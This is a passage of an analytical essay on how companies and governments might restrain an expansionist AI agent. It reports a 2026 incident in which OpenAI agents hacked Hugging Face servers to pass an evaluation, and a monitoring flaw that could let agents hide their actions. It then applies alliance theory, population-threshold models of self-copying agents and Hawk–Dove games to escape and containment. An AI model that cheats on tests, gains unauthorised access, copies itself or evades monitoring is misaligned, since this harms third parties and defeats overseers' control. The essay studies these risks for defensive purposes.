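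The FTC may yet impose its own penalty. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and two weeks later it subpoenaed them for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested in September that if a developer instructs an agent in a cybersecurity test and the agent hacks somebody, the developer should be liable, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Such a rule would fill the gap in the Kill Switch Act. It would also make developers pay for harm to outsiders, which would give them a reason to act on alerts like the one of 27 June.

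The White House preferred self-regulation. Technology leaders signed a voluntary accord there on 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). President Trump considers AI development vital to the national interest and has resisted calls to slow it.

Calls to slow down, such as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, also met resistance in Congress. Lieu and the Republican Brett Guthrie both rejected a slowdown on 8 October, though both supported a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Guthrie argued that China would not stop. Supporters of a kill switch disagree about who should control it. Senator John Kennedy wants companies, rather than any government, to do so, which would leave the decision with the people who let the June run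 continue.

Voters appear to want more. In a poll cited by CBS News, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats promised investigations of AI companies and that members of both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety, which intends to help establish the causes when an AI system malfunctions. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) describes other bills, also in committee, that would pause the training of advanced systems until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations.

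The backlash that had already become law by then was mostly about data centres rather than the conduct of AI agents. Landes reports that voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Such measures make AI more expensive to run for careful and careless developers alike. Stigler's point about convicting the innocent applies here, because a penalty that falls on everyone gives nobody a reason to behave better, however angry the public is.

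### Self-correction, or a late and brief response

There is a good case that the system corrected itself. Hugging Face expelled the intruders, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, told Hugging Face and disclosed this publicly the next day. OpenAI also withdrew the model, invited critics in, twice stopped training it wanted to continue, and held back a product. When a research model escaped in September, the company contained it and immediately paused its most capable models, whereas in June it had let the run continue. No law required a pause, which suggests that reputation and the fear of regulation had some effect.

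OpenAI's response can also be read less favourably. The company had two months of warnings before the attack, and its first repair lasted about a day. Within ten weeks of blocking the evaluation, it had launched a more capable model and completed most of its second and last pause. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced that a pilot review had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

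Both readings fit the facts, and which matters more depends on what comes next. The response was probably good enough to prevent an exact repeat by agents like those of July. But Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that concentrating on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to remove the motive to cheat, and she wants rules enforced uniformly on all developers.

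The slow response was also survivable because the agents were trying to pass a test, and most of their activity ended when their runs did. Agents trying to keep running could have copied themselves to other people's computers in the eight weeks between their first unauthorised internet access and OpenAI's decision to block the evaluation. Pausing training or withdrawing a model would not have stopped those copies.

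## When coalitions form against a growing power

OpenAI could stop its own agents because they ran on machines it controlled. If an agent had copies on computers in several countries, or more resources than any single opponent, several firms or governments would have to act together to stop it. Scholars of international relations have long studied whether states act together when one of them threatens to dominate the rest. They have found that coalitions form, but not reliably, and not always against the strongest state.

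### Power and threat

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will prevent any one of them from dominating the others. Its most influential modern version comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no higher authority to protect them, so each must protect itself. If one grows strong enough to conquer the others, they arm themselves or form alliances to check it. This can happen even if no state wants a balance, since each is only trying to stay safe.

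Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, distinguish two ways of balancing. Internal balancing means building up one's own strength, which can include adopting the leading state's technology and institutions. External balancing means forming an alliance, or cooperating substantially in other ways, to prevent hegemony. Hegemony is one state's effective control over the foreign policy of others.

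A company that hardens its servers against an expansionist AI agent is balancing internally, while companies that agree to cut off the same agent are balancing externally. Hardening servers is more dependable because it doesn't require anyone else to keep a promise. Copying the leader is riskier, because a developer that builds an agent as powerful as its rival's has created another agent that might overreach.

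The political scientist Stephen Walt revised the theory in a 1985 article and in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states balance against threats, and that how threatening a state seems depends on its power, how near it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear. This helps explain why more states allied with the United States during the Cold War than with the weaker Soviet Union, whose intentions towards them seemed more aggressive. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States' lead over other states grew, but no serious coalition formed against it.

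If AI agents provoke people in the same way, how they expand matters. Suppose two agents each gain control of 10,000 processors without their principals' permission, one by earning money and renting them, the other by breaking into data centres. If people respond to power alone, they should worry about both equally. If Walt is right, they will act against the agent that broke in and may leave the other alone. Penalties would then give agents a reason to expand quietly rather than through open aggression, which is a weaker result than giving them a reason not to expand.

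Walt's theory is hard to test, because when no coalition forms, its defenders can conclude that the state wasn't threatening enough. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, notes that critics regard such refinements as redefinitions meant to rescue a flawed theory. Kaufman and colleagues prefer to ask whether states balance against power. They argue that states must oppose the strongest among them to prevent hegemony, even when a weaker neighbour frightens them more.

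Fiammenghi proposes that the effect of power on a state's security changes as the state grows. At first, more power makes it safer, because it can deter rivals and attract allies. Beyond a certain point, more power makes it less safe, because its allies desert it and its opponents mobilise. If it keeps growing, it becomes too strong for any group to defeat, and the others have no choice but to side with it. A state that might reach this last stage has a reason to accept the dangers of the middle one, so penalties that only begin in the middle stage have to stop the state before it reaches the last.

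### Three actors with power 40, 35 and 25

Let A, B and C have power 40, 35 and 25. A is stronger than either of the others, but B and C together have 60. If B and C can count on each other's help, A gains nothing by attacking either of them, and they may never have to fight.

The table shows what each would have after two of them defeated the third, assuming that the larger side always wins, fighting destroys nothing and the winners divide the loser's power in proportion to their own. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) works through a similar example with powers of 9, 6 and 3.

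| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| B and C defeat A | 0 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| A and C defeat B | 61.5 | 0 | 38.5 |
| A and B defeat C | 53.3 | 46.7 | 0 |

B and C each do best by combining against A, but siding with A is still far better than facing the other two alone. Suppose C can join A now or wait for B, and will lose everything if B joins A in the meantime. Waiting is worth it only if C is more than 92% sure that B will side with it (38.5/41.7). In the same position, B would have to be more than 80% sure of C. A can also raise its offer to C. If A promised C 43 after B's defeat, C would do better with A than with B, and A would still end up with 57, well above its original 40.

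But C would be unwise to rely on that promise. Once B was gone, A would have more than half of all the power and could take the rest. Helping B destroy A is dangerous for the same reason, since B would then have 58.3. C's safest policy is to help whichever of the others is under attack, but to stop before its partner becomes dominant.

Some theorists expect three-power systems to be peaceful. As Motin reports, R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1986 that if three powers are roughly equal, a neutral one must always assist the victim of an attack, because it could not match a victor that had absorbed the victim's resources. On his argument, no power would ever be eliminated. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, in *The Balance of Power* (1989), added that three powers are more stable than two, because if one of two powers weakens, there is no third to make up the difference.

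Actors can survive and still lose power. B and C could agree to destroy A and end up with 50 each, leaving neither able to conquer the other. A could prevent this by giving 15 to B, so that B had 50 and A and C had 25 each. B would then have no reason to join C in attacking A, because C would need all of A's remaining power to be safe from B. All three would survive, but B would be stronger than A had been at the start. A coalition that restrains the strongest actor can therefore help another to expand.

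Motin thinks that three-power systems are more warlike than others, because any cooperation between two powers threatens the third's existence and the third has nobody else to turn to. In three historical cases, one in the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and two in China in the third and sixth centuries AD, he finds that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, which supports the prediction from the table. But when one power abruptly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race to seize what it had. Even a cautious actor in such a system therefore has a reason to keep growing, because becoming weak is dangerous as well as becoming strong.

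Motin chose his cases because each had three great powers, not because balancing had succeeded in them. But clear three-power systems are rare, and three cases are too few to establish how often balancing alliances form.

### How often states have balanced

European history provides the best support for the theory. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were further from dominance. This suggests that opposition began only when a state was already very strong.

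Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the last five centuries great powers often allied against the leading power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and coalitions against it were fewer and smaller when power in the global system was more concentrated. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers provoke less opposition because they care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. This fits Walt's view that power alone does not provoke a coalition.

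The European findings show that coalitions can form repeatedly against a would-be conqueror. But an alliance may form too late or be too weak to stop the conqueror, so the number of alliances does not measure how often they worked. Kaufman and colleagues cite Ludwig Dehio's argument that powers on Europe's edges, notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered the European system and restored its balance. They add that scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so evidence from Europe cannot confirm that the theory applies elsewhere.

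A group of researchers assembled eight case studies of ancient and non-European systems, including the Middle East during Assyria's rise, the Greek cities facing Persia, Rome's expansion, ancient India and China, the Americas between 1400 and 1800, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. They examined both whether states tried to balance and whether a balance survived, since a sincere attempt might have failed for other reasons. They repeatedly found hegemony. Assyria's neighbours failed to stop its rise, the Greek-ruled kingdoms failed to stop Rome, and the other Chinese states failed to stop Qin, which unified China in 221 BC. The group's wider survey of world history also found that systems with several great powers frequently gave way to domination by one.

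Kaufman and colleagues argued that their choice of cases was unimportant because one clear counterexample refutes a theory that claims to hold everywhere. That argument works against the universal claim, but eight chosen cases cannot establish whether balancing fails 30% or 70% of the time, which someone relying on it would want to know. The number of failures also depends on how hierarchy is defined. They classify a system as mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, so Rome qualifies even though Parthia, a powerful empire to its east, remained independent. Under a stricter definition, fewer cases would count as failures.

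The scholars concluded that hegemony is likely when a conqueror can govern what it takes well enough to grow stronger, and when no new powers enter from outside. These conditions are more useful than an average success rate because we can ask whether they apply to AI agents. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, similarly concludes that at most a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory might be saved. That version would keep the claim that there is pressure to balance but drop the prediction that a balance results. If it is right, an expansionist agent could expect resistance but couldn't tell whether that resistance would be enough to stop it.

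### Which conditions carry over to AI agents

It is not obvious what counts as a single actor among AI agents. Historians face a similar problem with Hezbollah, which could count as an independent actor, part of the Lebanese state or a tool of Syria or Iran. Kaufman and colleagues count groups as actors if they deal with states autonomously, especially if they control armed forces. A thousand copies of one AI model working for a hundred customers might be a thousand weak actors or a single strong one, depending on whether they act together. Someone who counted them separately would see no dominant power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face began as separate runs but ended up attacking together.

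Copying also makes defeat less final. If a coalition shuts down 99 of an agent's 100 copies, and the survivor finds enough computers for every copy to make one more each day, there will be 128 copies after a week. The coalition has to find nearly all of the copies or take away the computers they need.

Fast growth leaves less time to form a coalition. Suppose the strongest actor has 40 units of power and its opponents hold steady at a combined 60. If the strongest grows by 3% a year, it takes 14 years to overtake them, long enough for governments to notice, negotiate and rearm. At 10% a month, it takes five months. In Fiammenghi's terms, the agent passes quickly through the stage in which opponents can still make growth dangerous for it. Opponents that also use AI might grow just as fast, but they would still have to agree on whom to oppose.

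Territory helps determine who responds first to a growing state. Its neighbours are its most likely victims, and they can often resist with little effort by defending their own land. An agent on the internet can reach a company in Sydney about as easily as one in San Francisco, so nobody has a neighbour's reason to act first. The example of the sea powers also suggests that an agent that wants customers or data may provoke less opposition than one that takes things by force.

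Conquest may also benefit an AI agent more than it did many empires. Kaufman and colleagues note that people attached to their local identity resist foreign rule more fiercely, and empires that conquer them are likely to face frequent rebellions. An AI agent that steals a server faces no such rebellion, although the owner may disconnect the server. If the agent can keep it running, the server adds to the agent's power at once, so the first condition for hegemony may be easier to meet than it was for Assyria or Rome. The second condition depends on newcomers. New AI developers could restore a balance, much as Russia and the United States did in Europe, but only if they could obtain enough chips and electricity.

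The intentions of states and AI agents are hard to read. Governments can hide their plans, so many theorists conclude that states must judge one another by their capabilities instead. An AI agent's purposes may be unclear even to its developer, and its capabilities are also hard to measure. But a developer can run the same model through thousands of simulated temptations, which nobody can do to a foreign government, and this could reveal a threat before the agent does any harm. If only the developer sees the results, though, other people may not know there is anything to balance against.

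AI agents may be easier to restrain than states, and the strongest reason to expect this is that they depend on hardware that people own. A state controls its own territory and army, so its opponents need comparable strength to defeat it. An AI agent on a rented server can be far more capable than the server's owner and still lose its access when the owner cuts the power. One willing owner may therefore be enough to restrain an agent without a coalition.

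This advantage shrinks once the agent has copies on machines belonging to many owners. An alliance of states can succeed without every state joining, provided its members are strong enough. But if an agent can rebuild itself from a single copy, one data centre owner who refuses to cooperate could undo everyone else's work.

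## Why coalitions form late or not at all

Actors may fail to stop an expansionist agent in time even when they all want to and are strong enough. Each may leave the job to somebody else (buck-passing). A government or company may be too divided to respond properly (underbalancing). Some actors may side with the growing agent because they expect a share of its gains (bandwagoning). Others wait because they expect to be stronger later.

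### What waiting costs

Suppose that 20 AI agents hold 5 units of resources each. One of them doubles its holdings every period while the other 19 agents' holdings stay the same, and a coalition wins if it holds more resources than the growing agent. The table shows how many opponents a winning coalition needs. The last column gives the chance that enough join if each has an independent 50% chance of joining.

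| Doublings so far | Growing agent's units | Opponents needed, out of 19 | Chance that enough join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 99% |
| 3 | 40 | 9 | 68% |
| 4 | 80 | 17 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 160 | no coalition is enough | 0% |

Opponents who judged by the first two doublings would think they had plenty of time, but two doublings later their chance of success would be about 1 in 2,700.

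The incentive to join is also very weak at the start, when a coalition would be easiest to form. One opponent's decision then changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other 18 joins, and the chance of that is about 1 in 15,000. After three doublings, the chance that its decision changes the outcome is about 1 in 6, but the coalition then needs nearly half of the opponents.

If the agent takes its units from the others instead of finding new ones, the others have even less time to form a coalition. After three doublings it has absorbed seven opponents, and a coalition needs nine of the remaining 12 to win. After four doublings, no coalition can win.

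### Leaving the work to others

John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that threatened states are strongly tempted to pass the buck, leaving another state to fight the aggressor. A state that does this saves its own soldiers and money, and may gain power relative to the other two if they wear each other down. Mearsheimer thought that the United States benefited in this way from delaying the Normandy landings until late in the Second World War, when the German and Soviet armies had exhausted each other. But the state left to fight may lose, and the aggressor may come out stronger.

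Christensen and Snyder's *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) tries to explain when states take this risk. It starts from Waltz's observation that several roughly equal powers can make two opposite mistakes, buck-passing and chain-ganging. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because its own security depends on that ally.

In their view, the choice depends on whether leaders believe attackers or defenders have the advantage. Leaders who expect attackers to win quickly think an ally left alone will soon fall, so they help at once and without conditions. Leaders who expect defenders to hold out see less need to hurry. The ally may stop the aggressor alone, and even if it loses, a long war should leave the aggressor too weak to be much of a threat.

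Russia behaved in both ways within 25 years. In August 1914 it feared that Germany would defeat France within weeks, so it invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilised, and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. In 1939 Stalin announced that the Soviet Union would not fight other countries' wars for them. He expected France and Britain to hold out for long, and was astonished by France's collapse in 1940. Christensen and Snyder think that leaders misjudged the military situation both times, probably in part because they had drawn their lessons from the previous war. Defenders had the advantage in 1914, but conditions favoured attackers much more by the late 1930s.

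France's behaviour shows how much a delay can strengthen an expansionist state. In September 1938 Hitler would have needed most of his army to defeat Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions. That would have left only eight German divisions and 517 bunkers in the west, where France would have had a seven-to-one advantage in divisions. France didn't fight then, but it declared war a year later over Poland, when Germany had 35 divisions and 11,283 bunkers in the west. Hitler had also taken over Czechoslovakia's arms industry, so he was gaining strength from the states that might have opposed him.

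Christensen and Snyder attribute the change to Britain's attitude. Britain offered no help in 1938, but by 1939 it had guaranteed Poland and was enlarging its army, so France could expect a British force to share the fighting. By then, however, Germany was much stronger.

The role of beliefs is less clear in this case. Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, warned French politicians that attacking the German fortifications would be like another Battle of the Somme, but told the British prime minister that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder take this as a sign that France's wish to pass the buck at least partly shaped its military estimates. If so, correcting the estimates would not have been enough to make France act.

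Historians also dispute the comparison with 1914. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the First World War. If that is right, buck-passing in the 1930s could still have happened for the reasons Christensen and Snyder give, but without the contrast with 1914, their evidence that beliefs about attack and defence made the difference is much weaker.

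### Joining the stronger side for gain

Some states don't just stand aside but join the stronger side. Walt defined bandwagoning as aligning with the source of danger, and he found it much rarer than balancing. Schweller (1994) objected in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that Walt looked only at how threatened states respond, which leaves out states that join the stronger side for gain. Italy declared war on France in 1940, and Stalin joined the war against Japan in 1945, mainly for a share of the spoils.

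Schweller argues that states balance to keep what they have and usually bandwagon to get more. States need a serious threat to balance but only an opportunity to bandwagon, so a growing power may attract partners even while it frightens its neighbours. As Napoleon's power grew, France gained alliances with Spain, Russia, Austria and Prussia. Some of these alliances followed crushing defeats, so fear must also have played a part. Schweller's examples show that bandwagoning for gain happens and that Walt's method would miss it, but not how often it happens.

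A defector weakens a coalition more than an absentee does, because it also adds its resources to the other side. After four doublings in the earlier example, the growing agent holds 80 units and its opponents hold 95. Three absentees would be enough to prevent the opponents from winning, but so would two defectors, who would bring the growing agent to 90 and leave the rest with 85.

An expansionist AI agent might find partners among people who don't feel threatened by it. A cloud company earns money by renting servers to it, and investors may profit if its maker does. An agent could also offer other AI agents computing power in return for their help or silence, although how well this worked would depend on what those agents wanted.

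### Divided governments

A decade later, Schweller turned to states that neither join a threatening power nor respond to it properly. In *Unanswered Threats* (2004), he describes underbalancing as failing to recognise a dangerous threat, choosing not to react to it, or reacting feebly and unwisely. Schweller attributes it to four features of a country's domestic politics:

- elite consensus, or how far leaders agree about the threat and what to do about it;
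- elite cohesion, or how well the leadership holds together;
- social cohesion, or how united the society is;
- the vulnerability of the government or regime, or how easily it could lose power.

Interwar Britain and France are among his test cases. France had trouble with all four. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, France had a caretaker government and an election was seven weeks away. When they entered Austria two years later, France was between governments. The left and right were bitterly hostile to each other, and some conservatives feared communism at home more than they feared Hitler.

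British governments had large majorities, so political vulnerability explains less in their case. They mainly struggled to agree on a policy. Anthony Eden resigned as foreign secretary in February 1938 over the prime minister's approach to Italy, and another minister, Duff Cooper, resigned over the Munich agreement that autumn.

Domestic division and buck-passing are hard to tell apart because both can lead to inaction. A buck-passing state should act once it has a partner, but a state paralysed by division may not act even then. France declared war after Britain committed itself, which fits buck-passing better, although domestic quarrels may have made France more dependent on Britain.

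Uncertainty about the threat may also explain some of the delay. Robert Kaufman (not the Kaufman who co-wrote the study of world history) blamed democratic politics for the slow response to Hitler. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before Munich and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller found this reply convincing in 1994, though he later centred his own theory on domestic politics.

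### Waiting in order to prepare

The slow response may also have been deliberate. Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argued in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008) that British leaders understood the danger from Germany and did not expect concessions to prevent war for good. They believed that Germany had pulled ahead by 1936, but that British rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade. On this account, Britain used appeasement (one-sided concessions to avoid war, at least for a while) to delay the fight until it had a better chance of winning.

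Delay makes sense if the side that waits gains strength faster than its opponent. In the doubling example, suppose that the 19 opponents grow by half every period while the expansionist agent doubles. Together they could still win after ten periods, instead of four if they did not grow. But their relative position worsens every period, so rearming only reduces the harm from waiting. To benefit from waiting, they would have to more than double each period.

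By this standard, the year after Munich had mixed results. Britain used it to build fighter aircraft and radar stations that proved vital in 1940, but on land Germany gained far more than France did. Ripsman and Levy's argument is about what British leaders intended, so it could be right even if the delay was a mistake.

Leaders who merely hesitated can also claim afterwards that they delayed in order to prepare. What they did during the delay is better evidence. A company may be right to leave an intruding AI agent running for a day while it traces every copy, so that it can remove them all at once. If it leaves the agent running because the first alert looked minor, it gives the agent time to grow and gains nothing by waiting.

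### A population threshold for AI agents

In the doubling example, the agent grows no matter how small it is. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a small group of AI agents would die out but a larger group of the same agents would keep growing. The agents break into computers and use them to run more agents. Meanwhile, some agents exhaust their computing budgets or lose access to their machines, and people find and shut down others.

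Suppose there are N agents, which work together on one attempt to add more. The attempt succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, it adds κ new agents for each existing one, and in the same period a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears. The expected change in the population over the period is

N × (κp − μ).

The population grows if p, an agent's chance of success, is greater than μ/κ, the success rate at which additions exactly replace losses. If the agents work separately, p does not depend on how many others there are, so the population either grows at every size or shrinks at every size.

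Collaboration changes this, because agents that divide the work and share discoveries may succeed more often as their number rises. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2 to the power −β, where β measures how much collaboration helps. If a group of tested size N₀ succeeds with probability p₀, the population starts to grow once it exceeds

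N₀ × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In their illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses. With β set at 0.035, doubling the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Even with this weak effect, agents can replace their losses above a threshold of about 463. A developer that tested 16 agents would see that they could not sustain themselves and might wrongly conclude that 1,000 couldn't either.

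Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

The model does not include the effort of enforcement, but it implies that acting early takes less effort. If κ is 1, a successful attempt doubles the population. Stopping growth then requires enforcers and ordinary mishaps to eliminate a combined total per period of just 2 agents or fewer when there are 16, about 93 when there are 463, and about 2,800 when there are 10,000. Below the threshold of 463 agents, existing losses are enough to make the population die out. Above it, enforcers have to raise the loss rate or remove enough agents at once to bring the population back under the threshold. The second option means removing about 540 agents out of 1,000, or about 9,540 out of 10,000.

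A threshold would also make the enforcers' task easier in one way. If a small group of copies dies out by itself, a coalition can miss a few hundred and still succeed.

Nobody has measured whether such a threshold exists. Crawley and Tanaka chose illustrative values for the success rate, the gain from each success and the loss rate. They also assume that the same fraction of agents disappears at every population size, and that the agents don't run short of computers to take over. The first assumption may be too pessimistic, since large groups are easier to notice. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI drew serious attention only after their activity brought down a server.

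Crawley and Tanaka use measurements from OpenAI, which reported how often groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents succeeded on two benchmarks. One required agents to write a working attack for a known software flaw, and the other to find obscure information on the web. Neither tested whether agents could set up more agents. For the software attacks, the fitted values of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. With the other values unchanged, the threshold would range from about 1,780 agents down to about 88. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extrapolating from them.

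The threshold might not exist. Crawley and Tanaka also consider agents that share a communication channel or coordinator with limited capacity, so that extra agents eventually add almost nothing. In their example, the population shrinks at every size if β is below about 0.026, which is slightly above the lowest value they fitted. In another version, crowding makes large groups less effective, and the population grows only if it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

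They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and measure how their abilities change. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity-related tasks go up to only 16 agents. That gap is a good reason to run larger tests, even if the model is wrong.

### Which causes of delay apply to AI

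AI developers have strong reasons to leave policing to each other, since a developer that investigates a rival's agent does the work while all of them benefit. Believing that attackers have the advantage may not make a developer act sooner. Russia hurried to help France in 1914 because it thought its own safety depended on France's survival. A developer rarely depends on a competitor's survival, and might even gain customers if the competitor failed, so it could respond to the danger by protecting only its own systems.

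All of these causes of delay can affect governments. American lawmakers who agree that AI systems need a kill switch disagree about who should control it, so they lack the kind of consensus that Schweller considers important. A government may also wait for another to act, or tolerate an expansionist agent that enriches domestic companies.

AI agents acting as enforcers could avoid some of these delays. They don't face elections, they can exchange proposals in seconds, and copies of the same model may disagree less than members of a cabinet do. Slow deliberation is the cause of delay most likely to ease. But if each agent needs its owner's permission before it cuts off another, the coalition still has to wait for people to decide. Faster deliberation also helps little if nobody understands the warning, as happened for much of the 23 days between OpenAI's June alert and its decision to block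 the evaluation.

The growing agent may be faster too. If it doubles every day, a coalition that takes three days to agree needs nine members in the earlier example, while one that agrees within an hour needs two. If the growing agent doubles every hour, a coalition that takes three hours also needs nine.

Fast agents are still tempted to leave the work to others, since they can quickly work out that somebody else might do it. Similarity between agents could make this better or worse. Suppose the 19 opponents are copies that always make the same choice, with a 50% chance that they all join. Their chance of success then stays at 50% from the start through the fourth doubling. That is much lower than independent agents' 99.9% at the start, but much higher than their 0.04% after four doublings.

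Opponents could reduce delay by agreeing in advance to cut off any agent that a member reports. This resembles the unconditional alliances that Christensen and Snyder describe, and it has a similar danger, because one member's mistake would commit all the others. If each of 19 members had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, independently of the rest, the coalition would have about a 17% chance of acting on a false alarm that month. Requiring alarms from two members would reduce this to about 1.5%, but when the first alarm was correct, the agent would keep growing while the coalition waited for the second.

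## Retaliators and punishers in evolutionary models

An agreement to cut off an intruder helps only if its members keep it. Evolutionary game theory studies whether a habit of fighting back could spread and last without an agreement, because agents with the habit do better and leave more copies of themselves. It is therefore suited to examining the claim that selection, rather than fear, will favour restraint.

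### Evolutionary stability

Biologists developed the theory to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and a mule deer will not attack a rival that turns away and exposes its side. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, argued that such restraint can benefit the individual, because reckless fighters get hurt when others fight back. The accepted explanation had been that restraint benefits the species.

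Their central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, describe it as a strategy that no rare alternative can outdo once everybody has adopted it. For the exact definition, let E(A, B) be the average payoff to an agent that uses strategy A against one that uses B. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy J, one of two conditions holds:

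- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so a newcomer using J does worse than the residents;
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so a newcomer does as well as the residents at first, but falls behind once users of J start to meet each other.

The second condition deals with ties. Without it, J could spread by luck until it was common. Payoffs here measure fitness.

### Hawks, Doves and Retaliators

The standard example is the Hawk–Dove game. Two agents compete for a prize worth V, such as a block of spare computing capacity. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove shares with another Dove and gives way to a Hawk. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C through injury, so each has an average payoff of (V − C)/2.

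If C is greater than V, neither type can take over. A lone Hawk among Doves takes the whole prize every time, but Hawks do worse as they multiply and meet each other. The population settles when a fraction V/C are Hawks. With V = 2 and C = 4, half are Hawks and the average payoff is 0.5, compared with 1 if everyone were a Dove.

A Retaliator shares with peaceful agents and fights those who attack. The table gives the payoff to the agent named on the left.

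| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 | (V − C)/2 = −1 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 | V/2 = 1 |
| Retaliator | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V/2 = 1 | V/2 = 1 |

Suppose a fraction r of the population are Retaliators, the rest are Doves, and a single Hawk arrives. The residents almost always meet each other and earn V/2. The Hawk earns r(V − C)/2 + (1 − r)V. It does worse than the residents when

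r > V / (V + C).

With V = 2 and C = 4, Retaliators must make up more than a third of the population for the Hawk strategy to decline. Hawks earn 0.8 and decline when Retaliators are 40% of the population, but earn 1.1 and spread when Retaliators are 30%.

This threshold is the break-even probability of punishment from the economics of deterrence. Compared with sharing, a Hawk gains V/2 when it meets no resistance and loses C/2 when it meets a Retaliator. If these are the gain G and the loss L, G/(G + L) equals V/(V + C). The same arithmetic therefore applies whether an agent weighs the odds in advance or leaves fewer copies after losing fights. Large prizes again make deterrence harder. If V rises to 20 while C stays at 4, Retaliators must make up more than 83% of the population.

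### Why the Retaliators dwindle

When there are no Hawks, Doves and Retaliators behave identically and both earn 1, so nothing keeps the Retaliators' share above a third, and it can drift downwards by chance. In software, this could happen if, for example, a developer drops a defensive feature that nobody has needed for a year.

Each Hawk incursion reduces the Retaliators' share of the population, even if it fails, because a Retaliator earns −1 from meeting a Hawk while a Dove earns 0. Suppose the population is initially half Retaliators and half Doves, and Hawks repeatedly arrive in waves that make up 1% of it, each dying out before the next. If each type grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, the residents can repel about 16 waves. By then Retaliators have fallen to about 37% of the population, and the next wave or the one after it spreads instead of dying out. The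 37% is slightly above the one-third threshold because the threshold assumes that Hawks are extremely rare.

Once the Hawks have spread, the Retaliators can't easily return. The population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, where both types earn 0.5 and a Retaliator earns 0. *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes* notes that this mixture is evolutionarily stable in the three-strategy game.

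A more valuable prize changes this. If V is 6 and C is 4, Retaliators must make up more than 60% of the population to keep Hawks out, but a Retaliator now earns 1 on average from fighting a Hawk, while a Dove still earns nothing. Each Hawk incursion then increases the Retaliators' share relative to the Doves'. Enforcers can therefore sustain their efforts more easily if what they recover is worth more than what they lose by fighting. A company defending its main servers is in that position, but one defending a forgotten test machine may not be.

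These results also assume that Hawks choose opponents at random. If Hawks can recognise Retaliators and attack only Doves, fighting back protects only the Retaliators. Retaliators then have a clear advantage over Doves and should increase, but until they do, Hawks can still easily exploit the Doves. Reputation can also encourage aggression. *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) added bystanders that watch fights and treat the contestants differently afterwards. Winning becomes more valuable because it impresses the bystanders, so animals fight more.

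### How biologists found the flaw

Maynard Smith recalled that the idea had started with Price. When he wanted to cite Price's paper, he found that it was unpublished, and he had to track Price down at an address in London.

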